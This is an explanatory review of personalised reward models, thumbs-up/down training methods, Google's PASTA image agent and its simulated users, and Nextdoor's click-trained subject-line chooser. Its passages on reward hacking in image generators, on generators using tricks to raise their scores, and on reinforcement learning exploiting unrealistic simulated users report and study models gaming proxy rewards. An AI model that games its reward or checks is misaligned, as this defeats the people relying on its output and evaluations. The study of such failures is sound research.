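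Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, prove that a random selection of yes-or-no answers can be enough to estimate such a table. With d₁ readers, d₂ articles, rank r and n answers, the average squared error per cell is, with high probability, at most

C·√(r(d₁ + d₂)/n),

provided that n is at least (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁d₂). In the example, this condition requires about 28 answers per reader. The bound shrinks slowly after that. Halving the squared error takes four times as many answers, and halving the typical error takes sixteen times as many.

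For the logistic model, C is proportional to α/(p(1 − p)), where α is the largest gap in the table and p is the chance of approval at that gap. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) is the reciprocal of the information in one answer. It is 4 when p is 50% and 51 when p is 2%, so very predictable answers make C large even with pooling.

The method needs readers to be somewhat inconsistent, because perfectly consistent answers do not show how far an article is from the threshold. A reader may judge each article only once, but the low rank lets the program compare her answers with those of many others.

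Davenport and colleagues show that recording only one bit loses little when the randomness is about as large as the differences in appeal. Observing each noisy appeal as a number would reduce the error by at most a constant factor. They also tested their method on film ratings from 1 to 5, after reducing each rating to a single bit. It did significantly better than standard matrix completion did with the original ratings.

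The theorem assumes that the answered cells are a random selection, but a steering rule shows people what it predicts they will like. Generated content causes a more basic problem, because nobody else has judged an article written for one reader, so its column is empty. The components must therefore be functions that can score a new text, and recent personal reward models compute them with language models.

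### A few personal weights

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) starts with a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible replies. GPT-4o proposes 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour, and a smaller language model scores every reply from 1 to 5 on each feature. The user picks her favourite reply to each question, and the system fits 20 weights to her choices. It uses no other users' answers and relies instead on what a language model has learned about how texts differ.

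After 64 questions about what a fantasy character should do, the system picked the right reply out of three in 69% of new cases. After 50 questions about how to explain things, it picked the right reply out of four in 75%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same choices reached 64% and 72%, although it fit the training answers almost perfectly. However, all the choices came from GPT-4o, which played ten characters and eight user profiles. Each profile was defined by three traits, so 20 features could easily cover them.

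Two other methods learn their components from people's choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which has two components and learns a starting point for the weights. During training, MRM adjusts the weights to fit a tenth of one person's choices, then measures the error on the other nine tenths. It changes the starting point and the components to reduce that error. Repeating this over many people should produce starting weights that need only a small adjustment for someone new. Using more than two components brought no noticeable improvement.

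*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes VRF, a method that uses 8 or 12 components. An encoder network reads a new person's choices and estimates her taste and how uncertain that estimate is. Components closer to the estimate get larger weights. After the language model has read the choices, calculating the weights takes less than a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that fit them step by step.

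Both teams tested their methods on people whose choices were not in the training data. PRISM contains conversations in which people rated chatbots' replies, and the Reddit data contain annotators' choices between two summaries of a post. The table compares the accuracy of each personal model with that of one model shared by everyone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method and data | Shared components | Examples from a new person | One model for all | Personal model |
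|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, PRISM | 2 | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| MRM, Reddit | 2 | 50 choices | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| VRF, PRISM | 12 | About 10 choices | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| VRF, Reddit | 8 | 50 choices | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| VRF, simulated users | 8 | 9 choices | 90.5% | 95.1% |

The two methods use different language models and data splits, so their scores are not directly comparable. With a newer underlying model, MRM reached 65.2% on PRISM. In every row with real annotators, personal weights added at most two percentage points. The gain was larger for the simulated users, whose preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, as the method assumes.

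Real annotators may agree about most things, contradict themselves, or differ in ways that ten choices don't reveal, and these tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Personal weights can also hurt performance. On PRISM, LoRe, an earlier factorisation method, did worse than the single model in both teams' tests.

VRF may be more useful for its probabilities. If the components disagree about which of two replies is better, it moves its forecast towards 50%, using

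σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the weighted average of the components' score differences, v is their variance and π is the usual 3.14. Suppose two components have equal weight. One favours the first reply by 4, and the other is indifferent. Then m is 2 and v is 4, so the forecast is 78% instead of 88%. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points compared with the single model. A program that sends an article only above some chance of approval needs forecasts it can trust. But these forecasts concern pairwise choices, so it would still have to learn the person's threshold separately.

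### How much general taste can predict

A reward model can do well on ordinary test data by recognising good writing, without any information about the reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate writing quality from fit to the reader. It uses 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of about five things that person wanted an answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that addressed them and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the replies that addressed the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 4.5.

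The best model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the intended reply in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject, and in 98% to 99% when it also had the person's list. Full knowledge of what the person wanted therefore raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points over general good judgement.

In the main test, the models had no information about the person, so the lower scores do not measure how well they personalise. When Ma, Gao and colleagues added the person's past questions, general reward models did worse. Using a separate model to first turn those questions into a predicted list reversed the drop and often raised scores above their original level. The researchers also trained five kinds of personal reward model, and none that received information about the person exceeded 71%.

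The upper figure may be slightly too high, since the same model wrote the replies from the lists and then judged them with the lists. Also, the people who asked the questions did not choose between the replies. Still, the results suggest that the main difficulty is using someone's history to work out what she wants, because applying a clear description is comparatively easy.

### Training the generator on thumbs

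A reward model must be paired with a rule for using its scores to steer generation. KTO and BCO instead train the generator directly on texts marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a separate reward model. They do not need two replies to the same prompt, which approve-or-reject data rarely contain. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and builds on them.

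Each method calculates a reward from the generator itself:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The logarithm is the same as in Branwen's PPO penalty. It compares the generator's current probability of writing text y for prompt x, π(y|x), with the probability before this training, ρ(y|x). The constant β sets the scale.

BCO, or binary classifier optimisation, uses these losses, which training tries to make small:

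- for a thumbs-up, −log σ(r − δ);
- for a thumbs-down, −log σ(−(r − δ)).

This is the logistic approval model with r as the appeal and δ as the threshold. BCO sets δ halfway between the average reward of the approved texts and that of the rejected ones. Training makes approved texts more likely and rejected texts less likely, with smaller changes once their rewards are far apart.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) is named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. Its loss is 1 − σ(r − z) for a thumbs-up and 1 − σ(z − r) for a thumbs-down, each multiplied by a chosen weight. The reference point z is the average reward of the other texts in the training batch, or zero if that average is negative.

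BCO and KTO differ most on surprising answers. Suppose a person approves a text whose reward is 3 below the reference point, so the predicted chance of approval was only 5%. The slope of the loss there is 0.95 for BCO and, before weighting, 0.045 for KTO. KTO therefore changes the model very little in response to this approval. That could help if the person pressed the wrong button, but it could also waste a rare and informative answer.

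### Other people's writing as rejections

Ma, Zhao and colleagues wanted to use these losses for people who had written a lot but given no approve-or-reject feedback. For each user, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared language model. They treat everything that user wrote as approved and a random selection of other users' writing as rejected, intending the adapter to learn what distinguishes that user from everyone else.

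Labelling other people's writing as rejected causes a problem when the user shares some of their habits. Suppose she writes clear product reviews that mention the price, as many other people do. Their reviews then count as examples of what to avoid, so training discourages clear reviews that mention the price along with the habits she doesn't share.

The remedy comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known positive examples and a mixture whose labels are unknown. Other users' texts are the mixture. Suppose a share α of them, called the overlap, are texts the target user would have liked, and the rest are texts she would not. Let

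- A be the average loss from treating other users' texts as rejected;
- T be the average loss from treating the target user's own texts as rejected;
- N be the average loss on the texts that she truly would not want.

If the texts she would have liked resemble her own, their average loss is also T, so

A = αT + (1 − α)N.

Solving for N gives

N = (A − αT)/(1 − α).

Suppose A is 0.9, T is 1.5 and the overlap is 0.4. The shared texts account for 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the 0.9, leaving a purified loss of 0.3. The unwanted texts make up only 60% of the mixture, so dividing by 0.6 gives their average loss, 0.5. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a predicted approval of 59%, and a loss of 0.5 to 39%, so the generator separates the unwanted texts from hers better than the raw loss indicates.

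The method, C-BPO, minimises

P + max(0, A − αT)/(1 − α),

where P is the average loss from treating the user's own texts as approved. The true value of N cannot be negative, but a flexible model can fit the training texts so closely that the estimate is. If A fell to 0.5 in the example, the purified loss would be −0.1, and C-BPO would replace it with zero.

To estimate the overlap, Ma, Zhao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the user's texts from other people's. They divide its average score on other people's texts by its average score on texts of hers that it was not trained on. If these averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap is 0.25. This ratio measures how much other people write like her, which may differ from how much of their writing she would approve. A classifier that recognised her by her favourite subjects would give a low overlap even if she enjoyed reading about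 many others.

The correction also protects some shared qualities better than others. Suppose dry humour appears in 80% of her texts and 50% of other people's, with an overlap of 0.4. The formula estimates that it appears in (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8)/0.6, or 30%, of the texts she would not want, so training discourages it less. But if correct grammar appears in every text, the estimate is still (1 − 0.4)/0.6, or 100%. The correction has no effect on a quality that is equally common in her texts and other people's, so only the first term, which rewards her own texts, can preserve it.

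The correction seemed to help with shared qualities. In a test with similar users, BCO made the other users' words considerably less likely, and C-BPO reduced this effect.

### What C-BPO improved

Ma, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on five writing tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a generated text and the one the user wrote, from 0 to 1. OPPU trains an adapter only on the user's own texts.

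| Task | Past texts per user | OPPU | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 1,297 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 759 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 261 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 270 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 444 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO scored below OPPU on every task, so adding other people's writing as plain rejections was worse than ignoring it. With the correction, training on the same kind of data scored 0.012 to 0.034 higher than OPPU. CoPE, which has the language model write its own negative examples, scored closer to C-BPO, and slightly above it on Reddit posts by a second measure based on the longest sequence of words in common.

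No user approved or rejected anything in these experiments. C-BPO inferred its approve-or-reject labels from who wrote each text, and its output was scored by word overlap. The experiments therefore show that C-BPO imitates people's writing better, which is only indirect evidence that people would like its output more.

These users had also written hundreds of texts each, far more than the number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings most people give. In a separate test on the 40 users with the longest histories, Ma, Zhao and colleagues varied how much of each history they used. When they used less than half, training on one and a half times as much of other people's writing as the user's own gave worse results than training on equal amounts. The extra writing helped only when they used more of the user's history. This is discouraging for a program with only ten answers from a new reader, when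 borrowing would be most valuable.

The correction might work better for missing feedback than for authorship. Meta's developers could have treated chatbot replies without a heart as an unlabelled mixture of replies people liked and replies they didn't, instead of as rejections. However, the formula requires the replies with hearts to be typical of all the replies people liked, and they probably were not, because hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation.

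### Readers whom the components fit badly

Suppose a reader cares a great deal about puns and none of the 10 components measures them. Say this causes a typical error of 0.63 in an article's appeal, or a squared error of 0.4, however many answers she gives. With n answers at a 50% approval rate, the earlier formula gives these squared errors:

- 40/n + 0.4 for the shared components;
- 400/n for a separate model with 100 features that do cover her taste.

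The shared components predict better until she has given 900 answers; after that, her own model does. If the components fitted her well, with a squared error of only 0.04, they would predict better until 9,000 answers. A program should therefore rely less on other readers as she gives more answers, and it should do so sooner for an unusual reader.

Some models also restrict the weights. In VRF, they are positive and add up to 1, so a person's score is always a weighted average of the components' scores. If every component scores a cautious reply above a reckless one, every weighted average does too, and the model cannot represent someone who wants the reckless one. FaST allows negative weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes something that most people want.

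One of its simulated users, an aggressive half-orc barbarian called Grog, shows why this could matter. GPT-4o had written the options and chosen the best one for each character. A language model then rated how well these choices suited the characters, and gave Grog's 2.87 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.46. Thonet and colleagues suggest that the options were too polite for him. After they trained a generator with the weights fitted to his choices, its replies scored 3.30, much closer to the average of 3.55. The weights had captured what he tended to prefer, and the generator could go further in that direction than the original options did.

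It is harder to tell how many real people a shared model serves badly, because PRISM has few test choices per person, about nine in the version that Lee, Kweon and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues report that MRM predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of new users in PRISM, where guessing would get 50%. But if every user had nine test choices and the model were right 65% of the time for each of them, it would still get only about 37% right for the unluckiest tenth. The same calculation gives 42% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half, close to MRM's actual 44% and 53%. Chance alone could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent difference between users.

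MRM gives extra weight in training to the people it predicts worst. Without this weighting, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of people was 37.2% instead of 37.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. If many of those people had low accuracy only by chance, because the test was short, the extra weight mostly goes to noise and we should expect a small effect.

The Reddit data are better for finding badly served people because each annotator made about 3,750 choices. Accuracy in these data also dropped sharply for the users whose choices were hardest to predict, although it did not fall below chance. But the data cover only 40 annotators, all judging summaries.

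A publisher could test how well the model fits one reader by holding back some of her answers and comparing them with the model's predictions. With 50 held-back answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish a model that is right 65% of the time from one that is guessing. With fewer, the publisher has little way to tell whether other readers' answers help predict hers.

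## Google's simulated users for image generation

A user simulator predicts a person's approval and also produces her next action, such as picking one of several pictures, so another program can practise on it for whole sessions. Researchers at Google built one to train PASTA, an agent that helps people get the picture they have in mind from an image generator. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz et al., 2025) describes how they built and tested both.

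A session starts with a short prompt, such as "a white cat". On each of five turns, the agent offers four prompt expansions, which are longer or reworded versions of the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, makes four images from each expansion. The user sees the sixteen images in four columns, one per expansion, and picks a column. The agent uses these choices to decide what to offer next. In one simulated session, "A train is going down the train tracks" led to "Railroad journey, scenic view" and then to "Train in a vibrant, surreal dreamscape setting".

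### Sessions with real raters

About 100 paid raters completed more than 7,000 sessions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles text and images, wrote the expansions, and a program chose at random which ones to use. The raters saw only the images and picked the column containing the best one, judged by its quality and how well it matched what they had originally wanted.

A choice among four columns carries up to 2 bits, so a session of five choices carries up to 10 bits, compared with up to 5 for five approvals or rejections. After each session, the raters also scored every column from 1 to 5 and compared each turn's images with the previous turn's. A rater has to pick a column even if she dislikes all sixteen images, so the scores help show whether she liked what she picked. The comparisons show whether the session is getting her closer to what she wants.

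### A model with hidden types

The user model assumes that each person belongs to one of a fixed number of types and has that type's taste. The shared taste components in the previous section, by contrast, can blend in different proportions for each reader.

The model uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers. Extra layers adjust these lists for each type, and the match between the adjusted lists gives a score for how much that type would like an image made for a particular prompt. The model then combines the four scores in a column into a single number R, with more weight on the best image. The probability that the user picks column i is

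P(i) = e^(βR_i) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂) + e^(βR₃) + e^(βR₄)),

where β again measures how reliably she picks the better option. If the values of βR are 2, 1, 1 and 0, she picks the first column 53% of the time, each of the next two 20%, and the last 7%.

R is also the model's estimate of her satisfaction. This assumes that people choose whatever would satisfy them most, apart from random variation. Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that a column's position on the screen or her earlier choices could also affect what she picks.

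The model had no labels for the raters' types, so it learned the types by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, given her answers. The second adjusts each type's scores to predict those answers better, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to it. For example, if two types are equally common and a rater picks a column that type A would pick 60% of the time and type B 20%, she has a 75% chance of being type A. A second choice with the same probabilities raises that chance to 90%.

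Nabati and colleagues first trained the model on three public datasets of preferences about single images, then on the raters' sessions. Its predictions improved as they added types, up to about 16. Some types clearly favoured particular subjects, such as animals or food.

To simulate a session, the program draws a user type and a starting prompt at random. Gemini writes 25 possible expansions of the prompt in five categories, such as lighting or artistic style, and the program picks four at random from different categories. After the image generator makes the pictures, the user model picks a column of them and gives it a satisfaction score. Each session has five such turns, and Nabati and colleagues generated more than 30,000 sessions.

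### Learning which expansions to offer

The agent's task is to replace the random selection with a better one. There are 3,125 ways to pick four of the 25 expansions from different categories. To avoid evaluating them all, the agent gives each expansion its own value and averages the four to get the value of a set. A small language model, Gemma 2B, estimates these 25 values from the session so far.

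The value of an expansion is a forecast of the user's satisfaction at the end of the session if the agent offers that expansion now. An expansion can have a high value even if the user doesn't pick it, because her reaction to it is expected to improve later turns. But the average cannot represent the benefit of showing two contrasting options together, so the agent relies on the category rule for variety.

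The agent learns these values from recorded sessions by implicit Q-learning. Let h be the session so far, P the set of expansions that the program offered next, and r the reward, which is the satisfaction score on the last turn and zero before it. The method learns q(h, P), the value of offering P after h, and v(h), the value of having reached h. Training moves q towards

r + v(next h).

The fifth turn is the last, so q for that turn moves towards the final satisfaction score. On each earlier turn, q moves towards the value of the situation that the offer led to. An early offer therefore gets credit for a good final image.

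Implicit Q-learning fits v(h) to the q values of the offers recorded after history h, with errors weighted 0.7 when q is above v and 0.3 when it is below. This pulls v towards the better offers. If half of the offers recorded after a certain history have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, v is 0.7 instead of the average, 0.5. Using the value of the best possible offer would be less reliable, because most possible offers never appear in the recorded sessions and the highest estimate would be prone to the winner's curse.

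The user model also supplied the rewards for the real sessions. For each session, the program worked out the rater's most likely type and used that type's satisfaction score as the reward. So even the version of PASTA trained on real sessions alone took only the choices from people, and its goal still depended on the learned model.

### Real, simulated and mixed training

Nabati and colleagues trained three versions of the agent, one on real sessions, one on simulated sessions and one on both. They trained Gemini to imitate the agent's offers directly so that each version would be fast enough for live use. New raters then used the system and judged at each turn whether the image they had chosen was better than the previous one. The baseline was Gemini without this training. In a separate experiment, the simulated users scored the final images from 1,000 sessions with each version.

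| Training sessions | Result with real raters | Average score from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Better than the baseline | 8.70 |
| Simulated only | Slightly worse than the baseline | 9.26 |
| Both | Best | 8.81 |

Random selection scored 7.38 with the simulated users. The version trained only on simulated sessions did best with simulated users and worst with people, so testing only on simulated users would have led to the wrong choice. This version did worst with people even though it had more than four times as many sessions as the version trained on real ones. Simulated sessions were still useful alongside real ones. Nabati and colleagues conclude that the user model captures some of how people behave, despite its simple assumptions.

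The ranking of the three versions in the tests with real raters is less certain than the table suggests. Nabati and colleagues could not assign raters to versions at random, and they tested the versions at different times. Differences between the groups of raters could have caused small gaps, such as the slight decline.

Raters also compared the final images from the best version with the baseline's. The paper reports an "85% relative improvement", while *A collaborative approach to image generation*, Tennenholtz and Boutilier's (2025) summary for Google's research blog, states that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's images. These are probably different claims. If PASTA won 85% more comparisons than the baseline and there were no ties, it won about 65% of them. The blog post also states that the version trained on real sessions did not outperform the baseline, which contradicts the paper. The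 paper is more detailed, so its figures are safer to use.

When PASTA was used with a different image generator, Flux.1, without being retrained, the relative improvement was 20%. If that figure is read the same way, PASTA won about 55% of those comparisons. PASTA may therefore have partly learned which prompts suit Stable Diffusion XL.

### Two ways to need fewer answers

*FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, needs no user model and no training. It feeds pictures that the user liked or disliked into the image generator while the generator is making the next ones.

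A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. Its self-attention layers let each part of the picture use information from the other parts. FABRIC also gives these layers information from liked and disliked pictures. It adds noise to each of these pictures to match the new picture's noise level at that step, then runs them through the same network.

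The model makes two predictions of the noise at each step, n₁ with the prompt and n₀ without it, and uses

n₀ + g·(n₁ − n₀),

where g is usually greater than 1 and exaggerates the effect of the prompt. FABRIC lets n₁ draw on the liked pictures and n₀ on the disliked ones, which pushes the result towards the former and away from the latter.

In the tests, each round produced four images, and a program marked one as liked and one as disliked. Over three rounds, FABRIC did better than generating new images without feedback, both on a general preference score and on similarity to a target picture. But the images quickly became very similar. Randomly dropping words from the prompt restored some variety but made the images worse. It was also hard to get images unlike those the generator would already make from the prompt, so a user who dislikes everything in the first round may get little help.

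Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, do fit a model of the user's taste, but they plan the questions so that it takes fewer answers. Their method models appeal as a weighted sum of CLIP features and asks the user to pick one of four images. Before she has answered anything, it treats all four as equally likely choices. For a single feature with values x₁ to x₄, the information in her choice is then

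(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²)/4 − ((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4)²,

which is the variance of the feature across the four images. If brightness takes the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, the information is 1. If it takes the values 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, the information is only 0.005, because all four images are about equally bright. With many features, the method plans sets of prompts whose images differ along every direction that matters for predicting her choices.

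Schacht and colleagues tested this with ten styles, such as noir and watercolour, and had GPT-4.1-mini choose the images that best fitted each style. After 60 to 300 choices, the fitted model predicted about 60% of new choices correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It was about as accurate after 60 choices as after 300, but with random questions, accuracy fell when there were fewer answers.

The table compares what the methods ask of people.

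| Method | Answers it needs in advance | Answers from each user | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | More than 7,000 rater sessions, plus public preference data | 5 choices among four columns | People and simulated users |
| FABRIC | None | One like and one dislike per round | Scoring programs |
| Experimental design | None | 60 to 300 choices among four images | GPT-4.1-mini and simulated users |

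PASTA saves each user time by relying on a great deal of work from other people. FABRIC needs the least human effort overall, but it doesn't learn a score that a program could use to judge other candidates. Experimental design produces such a score but requires 60 choices, which is a lot for someone who wants one picture. The method in *Personalized Preference Fine tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) is closer to PASTA and trains an image generator on many users' preferences. With as few as four example choices from a new user, its images won 76% of comparisons with those of Stable Cascade, an existing generator.

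### What 70% accuracy leaves out

With enough types, PASTA's user model correctly predicted about 70% of the answers held back for testing, both on which column a rater picked and on whether she preferred her new choice to her previous one. Random guessing would get 25% of the column choices and 50% of the preferences right, so 70% is a much better result for the column choices.

Errors can add up over a session. If the model has a 70% chance of predicting each choice correctly, independently of the others, it will predict all five correctly only 17% of the time. After a wrong choice, the simulated session continues from a picture the real person would have passed over. Some errors are unavoidable because people are inconsistent. The 70% figure comes from sessions in which a real person made every earlier choice, so it doesn't measure how realistic a whole simulated session is.

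The recorded images also came from random offers, while a trained agent favours images that the model scores highly. As in best-of-N selection, this can make a rare flaw common. Suppose one recorded image in a thousand has overly bright colours, and the model wrongly gives all such images high scores. Only about 1.6% of sets of sixteen images contain one, so correcting the mistake would raise accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. But an agent that learned to request such images could put them in every set.

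Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of over-optimisation in image generators. When they trained a generator to maximise HPS, a score that predicts which images people prefer, the score rose but the pictures became oversaturated and unrealistic. Training on any of the scores they tried produced faults such as duplicated limbs and misshapen tennis rackets. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which only one had visible faults. HPS gave the image without faults the higher score in only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

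They then used about 200 example images to build a score for detecting such faults, and it was right 80% of the time. When they added it to HPS in training, realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained generator scored only 0.36 for realism, so training on HPS alone had still made the pictures more realistic on average, despite the faults.

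This kind of protection still seems necessary even with more data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators. Its developers still add a separate penalty for the tricks they have seen generators use to raise their scores.

PASTA has less room to exploit its user model because it changes only the prompts, not the image generator. It offers four of 25 expansions, so it can make any one of them at most 6.25 times as likely to appear as random selection would. This effect can build up over five turns, but PASTA can choose only from the expansions Gemini proposes.

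### Users who are too easy to please

Simulated users who write messages can be wrong in many more ways than those who only pick columns. Developers usually create the message-writing kind by telling a language model to play a person with a certain goal. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, argue that reinforcement learning will exploit any unrealistic feature of such a user. In one example, a language model plays a student who is new to linear algebra but immediately understands any explanation. A tutor trained with this student gets the same reward for a bad explanation as for a good one, so training doesn't teach it to explain well. In another example, a simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine, so an assistant trained with that shopper won't learn to ask what people care about.

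A second post, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, points out that people often discover their preferences along the way. A person may forget that she cares about a restaurant's atmosphere until she sees pictures of the interior. PASTA's simulated users cannot discover preferences this way, because each has a fixed type throughout. An agent trained only with them would have no incentive to offer something that might change a person's mind.

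In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one chatbot by reinforcement learning with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In the final test, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two chatbots side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The scores in the table are out of 100 and come from two language models that also supplied the rewards in training.

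| Chatbot | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a new simulated user | Wins against the untrained chatbot, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the chatbot's score by 20 points with that user, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. With a new simulated user, which had learned from a different set of real messages, the gain was 12 points. This was closer to people's judgment but still too high. The chatbot may have learned to suit the two judging models as well as the simulated user. Testing with a new simulated user is therefore a useful check, but it can still make a chatbot look better than it is.

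A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. When Suh and colleagues used larger models to role-play the user, the resulting chatbots did not improve significantly. Larger models did help when they were trained on real messages.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured how realistic simulated users are in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. Their index combines how the users behave, how often the service agent succeeds with them and how they rate the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely objected to mistakes, so the agent succeeded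 more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent higher than people did. The people were also following instructions, and real customers with their own money at stake might be even harder to please.

The two studies have conflicting results on simulators trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues got their best chatbot by training with a simulator of this kind, but UserLM-8B, which is also of this kind, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below GPT-5.1 at 73.5. UserLM-8B is a small model that learned from general conversations with chatbots, which may be poor preparation for playing an airline customer. The most realistic simulator may also not always be the best one to train with. *MIMESIS* (2026) recommends measuring both realism and usefulness for training. It introduces a simulator trained on human conversations, and agents that trained with it outperformed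 those that trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users. That test did not include real people, which is an important limitation given Suh and colleagues' results.

Like a reward model, a simulator needs fresh data as training changes the agent's behaviour. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly and starting simulated conversations from the openings of real ones. PASTA's developers could likewise collect new ratings of the images that the trained agent offers. Testing the user model on raters whose sessions were all kept out of training would also help. With only about 100 raters, a model could predict the choices of people in its training data well but still fail on a new person.

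## Clicks as approval at Nextdoor and Facebook

The choices used to build PASTA came from about 100 paid raters. A social network can collect millions of answers without paying anyone if it treats a click as approval and no click as rejection. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, did this in 2023 to choose subject lines for its emails. This was an early deployment of a generator guided by users' behaviour. Meta, which owns Facebook, used clicks to train a generator of advertising text.

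Each of these Nextdoor emails contains one post that the recipient might want to read, and the subject line used to be the post's first few words. Nextdoor then tried subject lines written by ChatGPT, as Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Let AI Entertain You*. For one post, the copied line was "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get" and ChatGPT's was "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" Recipients clicked only 56% as often with ChatGPT's line as with the copied one.

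Better instructions reduced the problem but did not solve it. Nextdoor then trained a reward model to choose between the two lines for each post. The table gives the change in sessions, or visits to Nextdoor, compared with always using the copied line.

| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes its own | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts the most interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
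| The reward model chooses between the extracted line and the copied one | +1% |

The final system also raised the number of weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. ChatGPT's lines were worse on average but still useful, because some posts begin badly. One post opened with "Good morning neighbors." and ChatGPT picked out "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" from further down. The reward model correctly predicted that more people would click on ChatGPT's line. For a health alert, it kept the copied line, which sounded more urgent.

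### From click tests to labels

Zeng and colleagues trained the reward model on A/B tests, which split users at random between two versions of something. For each post, one group received the copied line and another received ChatGPT's. The researchers divided the click rate of ChatGPT's line by that of the copied line. They counted ChatGPT's line as the winner if the ratio was above 1.10 and the copied line as the winner if it was below 0.90. They dropped posts with a ratio in between and posts that Nextdoor had sent fewer than 300 times. ChatGPT's line won in 40% of the roughly 50,000 examples that remained.

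Many of these labels were probably wrong. Nextdoor sends each post about 600 times on average. If 300 people receive each line and the true click rates are 5% and 6%, the lines would be expected to get 15 and 18 clicks, and chance can easily reverse that difference. Among posts like this that pass the 10% margin, the line with the lower true rate would get more clicks about one time in four, so even a perfect model would match only about 75% of the labels.

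Zeng and colleagues trained two versions of the reward model, both from a small GPT-3 language model. The yes/no version takes a post and one subject line, and learns to output "yes" if that line won its test and "no" if it lost. The line's score is the log probability of "yes". The pairwise version takes the post and both tested lines, in random order, and predicts which one won. With five candidates, the yes/no version scores each line once, while the pairwise version needs four comparisons, with each winner compared with the next candidate.

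In the yes/no version, a subject line gets a "yes" for beating one particular rival, even if 95% of recipients ignored it, and a good line that lost to a better one gets a "no". These labels record comparisons rather than approval, so Nextdoor can't read the score as a chance of approval or use it to decide whether an email is worth sending.

The yes/no version picked the winner in 66.9% of test pairs, and the pairwise version in at most 65.0%. Always picking the copied line would have been right about 60% of the time, so the yes/no version improved on that rule by about 7 percentage points. GPT-3.5, which had not trained on Nextdoor's clicks, got 42.5% right, slightly better than always picking ChatGPT's line would have done.

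When the yes/no version chose ChatGPT's line, that line had won with users 67% of the time. But it chose ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the pairs where that line had won. By these figures, it chose ChatGPT's line in about 22% of all pairs. If live posts were similar, the whole gain came from changing about one subject line in five.

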